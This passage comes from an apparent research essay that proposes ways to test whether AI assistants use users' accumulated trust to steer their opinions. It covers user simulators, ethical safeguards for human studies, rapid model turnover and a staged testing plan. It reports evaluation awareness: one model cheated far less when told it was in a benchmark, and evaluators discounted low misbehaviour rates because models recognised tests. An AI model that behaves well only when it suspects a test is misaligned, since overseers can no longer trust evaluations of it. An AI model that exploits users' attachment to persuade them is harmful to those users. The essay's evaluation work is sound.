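Moore built a better simulator, which records what the simulated person believes and updates that record after each message. On a measure of how closely belief changes resembled those of real people, it scored 81, compared with 80 for a human reference and 64 for ordinary AI models playing people. This is encouraging for simulating single conversations. To build a similar simulator of trust over a month, researchers would first need records of how real people's trust develops, which the human study could supply.

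### Models that recognize a test

A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would with real users. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated safety tests. In 43% of transcripts, Anthropic found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice. The figures for three earlier Claude models were between 32% and 36%. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about how this changed the model's behaviour.

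One small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can change its behavior a lot. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice put Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation designed to tempt it into cheating. It cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the situation was part of a benchmark. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated 57% of the time without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

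The problem affects more than one company's models. According to Transformer, a publication about AI, Apollo Research said the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because the model so often recognized the tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a similar caution. Anthropic, however, reported only modest effects on Claude Sonnet 5's behaviour, even though the model's internal workings largely distinguished tests from real use.

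Long tests give a model more chances to notice signs that it is being tested. A simulated user might never make a typing error, go on holiday or lose interest halfway through a question. Researchers could make the histories more realistic by basing them on real conversations, with the users' consent. They could also run every history twice, telling the model in one run that it is being tested. If the model steers much less in that run, its behaviour depends on whether it expects a test. If there is no difference, the model may be consistent, or it may have suspected a test both times. When a model may suspect a test, researchers can therefore be more confident in a result that shows steering than in one that shows none.

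### Forming attachments in order to exploit them

Participants in the human study have to become attached to an assistant so that researchers can test whether the assistant can use that attachment. Keeping the assistant businesslike would be of limited help. In the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, people's sadness when conversations ended rose by an average of about 1.9 points a week on a 100-point scale, and it rose even with the least relationship-seeking models.

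Gressel and colleagues faced a harder version of this problem, because their participants didn't know that one partner was an AI. An ethics board approved the deception because it judged that the risks were no greater than those of everyday online messaging, that telling people beforehand would have ruined the experiment, and that no honest alternative was feasible. The researchers also had to debrief participants immediately afterwards and let them delete their data. They screened out people in severe distress, set up alerts for worrying words, had staff review the chats twice a day, and set rules for stopping a conversation. They reported no harm.

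Those safeguards would be hard to scale up from 22 people to 3,920. Reviewing every participant's chats twice a day for five weeks would mean 274,400 reviews. At a minute each, they would take more than 4,500 hours, so software would have to select the chats for a person to review.

A study with Robin and Wren could avoid some of the deception. Participants would know that both are AI systems. Researchers could tell them in the consent form, as Velez and colleagues did, that an assistant may try to persuade them of something, without specifying when or about what. The topic can be as harmless as library fines. Participants could also keep an ordinary version of their assistant afterwards so that they don't lose it abruptly.

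If a warning on the consent form halved the added effect from 3 points to 1.5, much as Orchinik and Rand's warnings halved opinion change, the study would need four times as many people, 15,680 instead of 3,920. An ethics board would then have to weigh a larger, more open study against a smaller, more deceptive one.

The week-nine survey also requires researchers to withhold the full explanation for a month. Having everyone read the other side of the argument the day after the steering makes the delay easier to defend, because nobody spends that month with only Robin's version. But anyone who seems upset should get the explanation at once, even if the study loses some data.

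The book experiments by Salvi and colleagues suggest that debriefing may not undo the persuasion. Researchers should therefore ask participants for their opinions again after the debriefing and offer more information to those who still hold the views Robin moved them toward. Participants should be able to delete their data, but this creates another form of dropout, because those who feel most manipulated may be the most likely to do it.

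### When the model is gone before the results arrive

The study takes nine weeks, not counting recruitment, ethical approval or analysis. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced those models on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 is dated 1 September, and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) followed on 9 November. If researchers had spent a month preparing a study of Fable 5, they would have sent out the last survey after the system card for its successor appeared. OpenAI released models just as quickly, publishing its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) 75 days after the one for GPT-6 Astra.

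Researchers would need the developer to keep the original version running unchanged until the study ended. They should also enrol all four groups at the same time, so that an unexpected update or a news story affects every group equally.

The results may still hold for newer models, because the added effect of prior contact depends partly on how people come to trust a familiar source, and that changes more slowly than software. But a newer model might be better at earning trust or at judging when to use that trust. Researchers could check by repeating the four-group experiment with the new model on a smaller scale, though a repeat with a few hundred people would detect only large differences from the old result.

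### A proposed sequence of tests

The following sequence is a proposal, not an established procedure. The sizes of the first three stages are rough suggestions.

| Stage | Who takes part | What it would look for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Simulation, a few days | Several hundred simulated users over ten sessions | Preparation for later steering, and behaviour that depends on expecting a test |
| 2. Existing users, about a week | A few hundred regular users of the assistant and as many users of a rival | A larger effect on people who already know the assistant |
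| 3. Pilot, about two weeks | A few hundred people in the four groups | Dropout, stability of opinions, signs of distress |
| 4. Full trial, nine weeks | About 3,920 people in the four groups | An added effect of 3 points or more |

The second stage would have the assistant make the same argument to people who have used it for months and to people who normally use a competitor. People chose their own assistants, so the groups may differ in other ways, and the result would only be a hint. But the stage is quick, and researchers wouldn't have to create new attachments, because regular users would already have formed any trust in the assistant.

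A developer should decide before each stage which results would justify moving to the next. Clear signs of preparation in the simulation would justify continuing. Finding none shouldn't end the process for a product with long memory and many regular users, since the model may have recognized the test and the simulated users may have been poor substitutes for people. The pilot would be too small to measure a 3-point effect, but it would replace the guesses of 0.8 and 20% with measured figures before the developer pays for the full trial.

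Few developers could run the full trial for every release. Developers could run it only for changes that affect the relationship between an assistant and its users, such as a longer memory, a companion persona or paid recommendations, and use the first two stages for ordinary upgrades.
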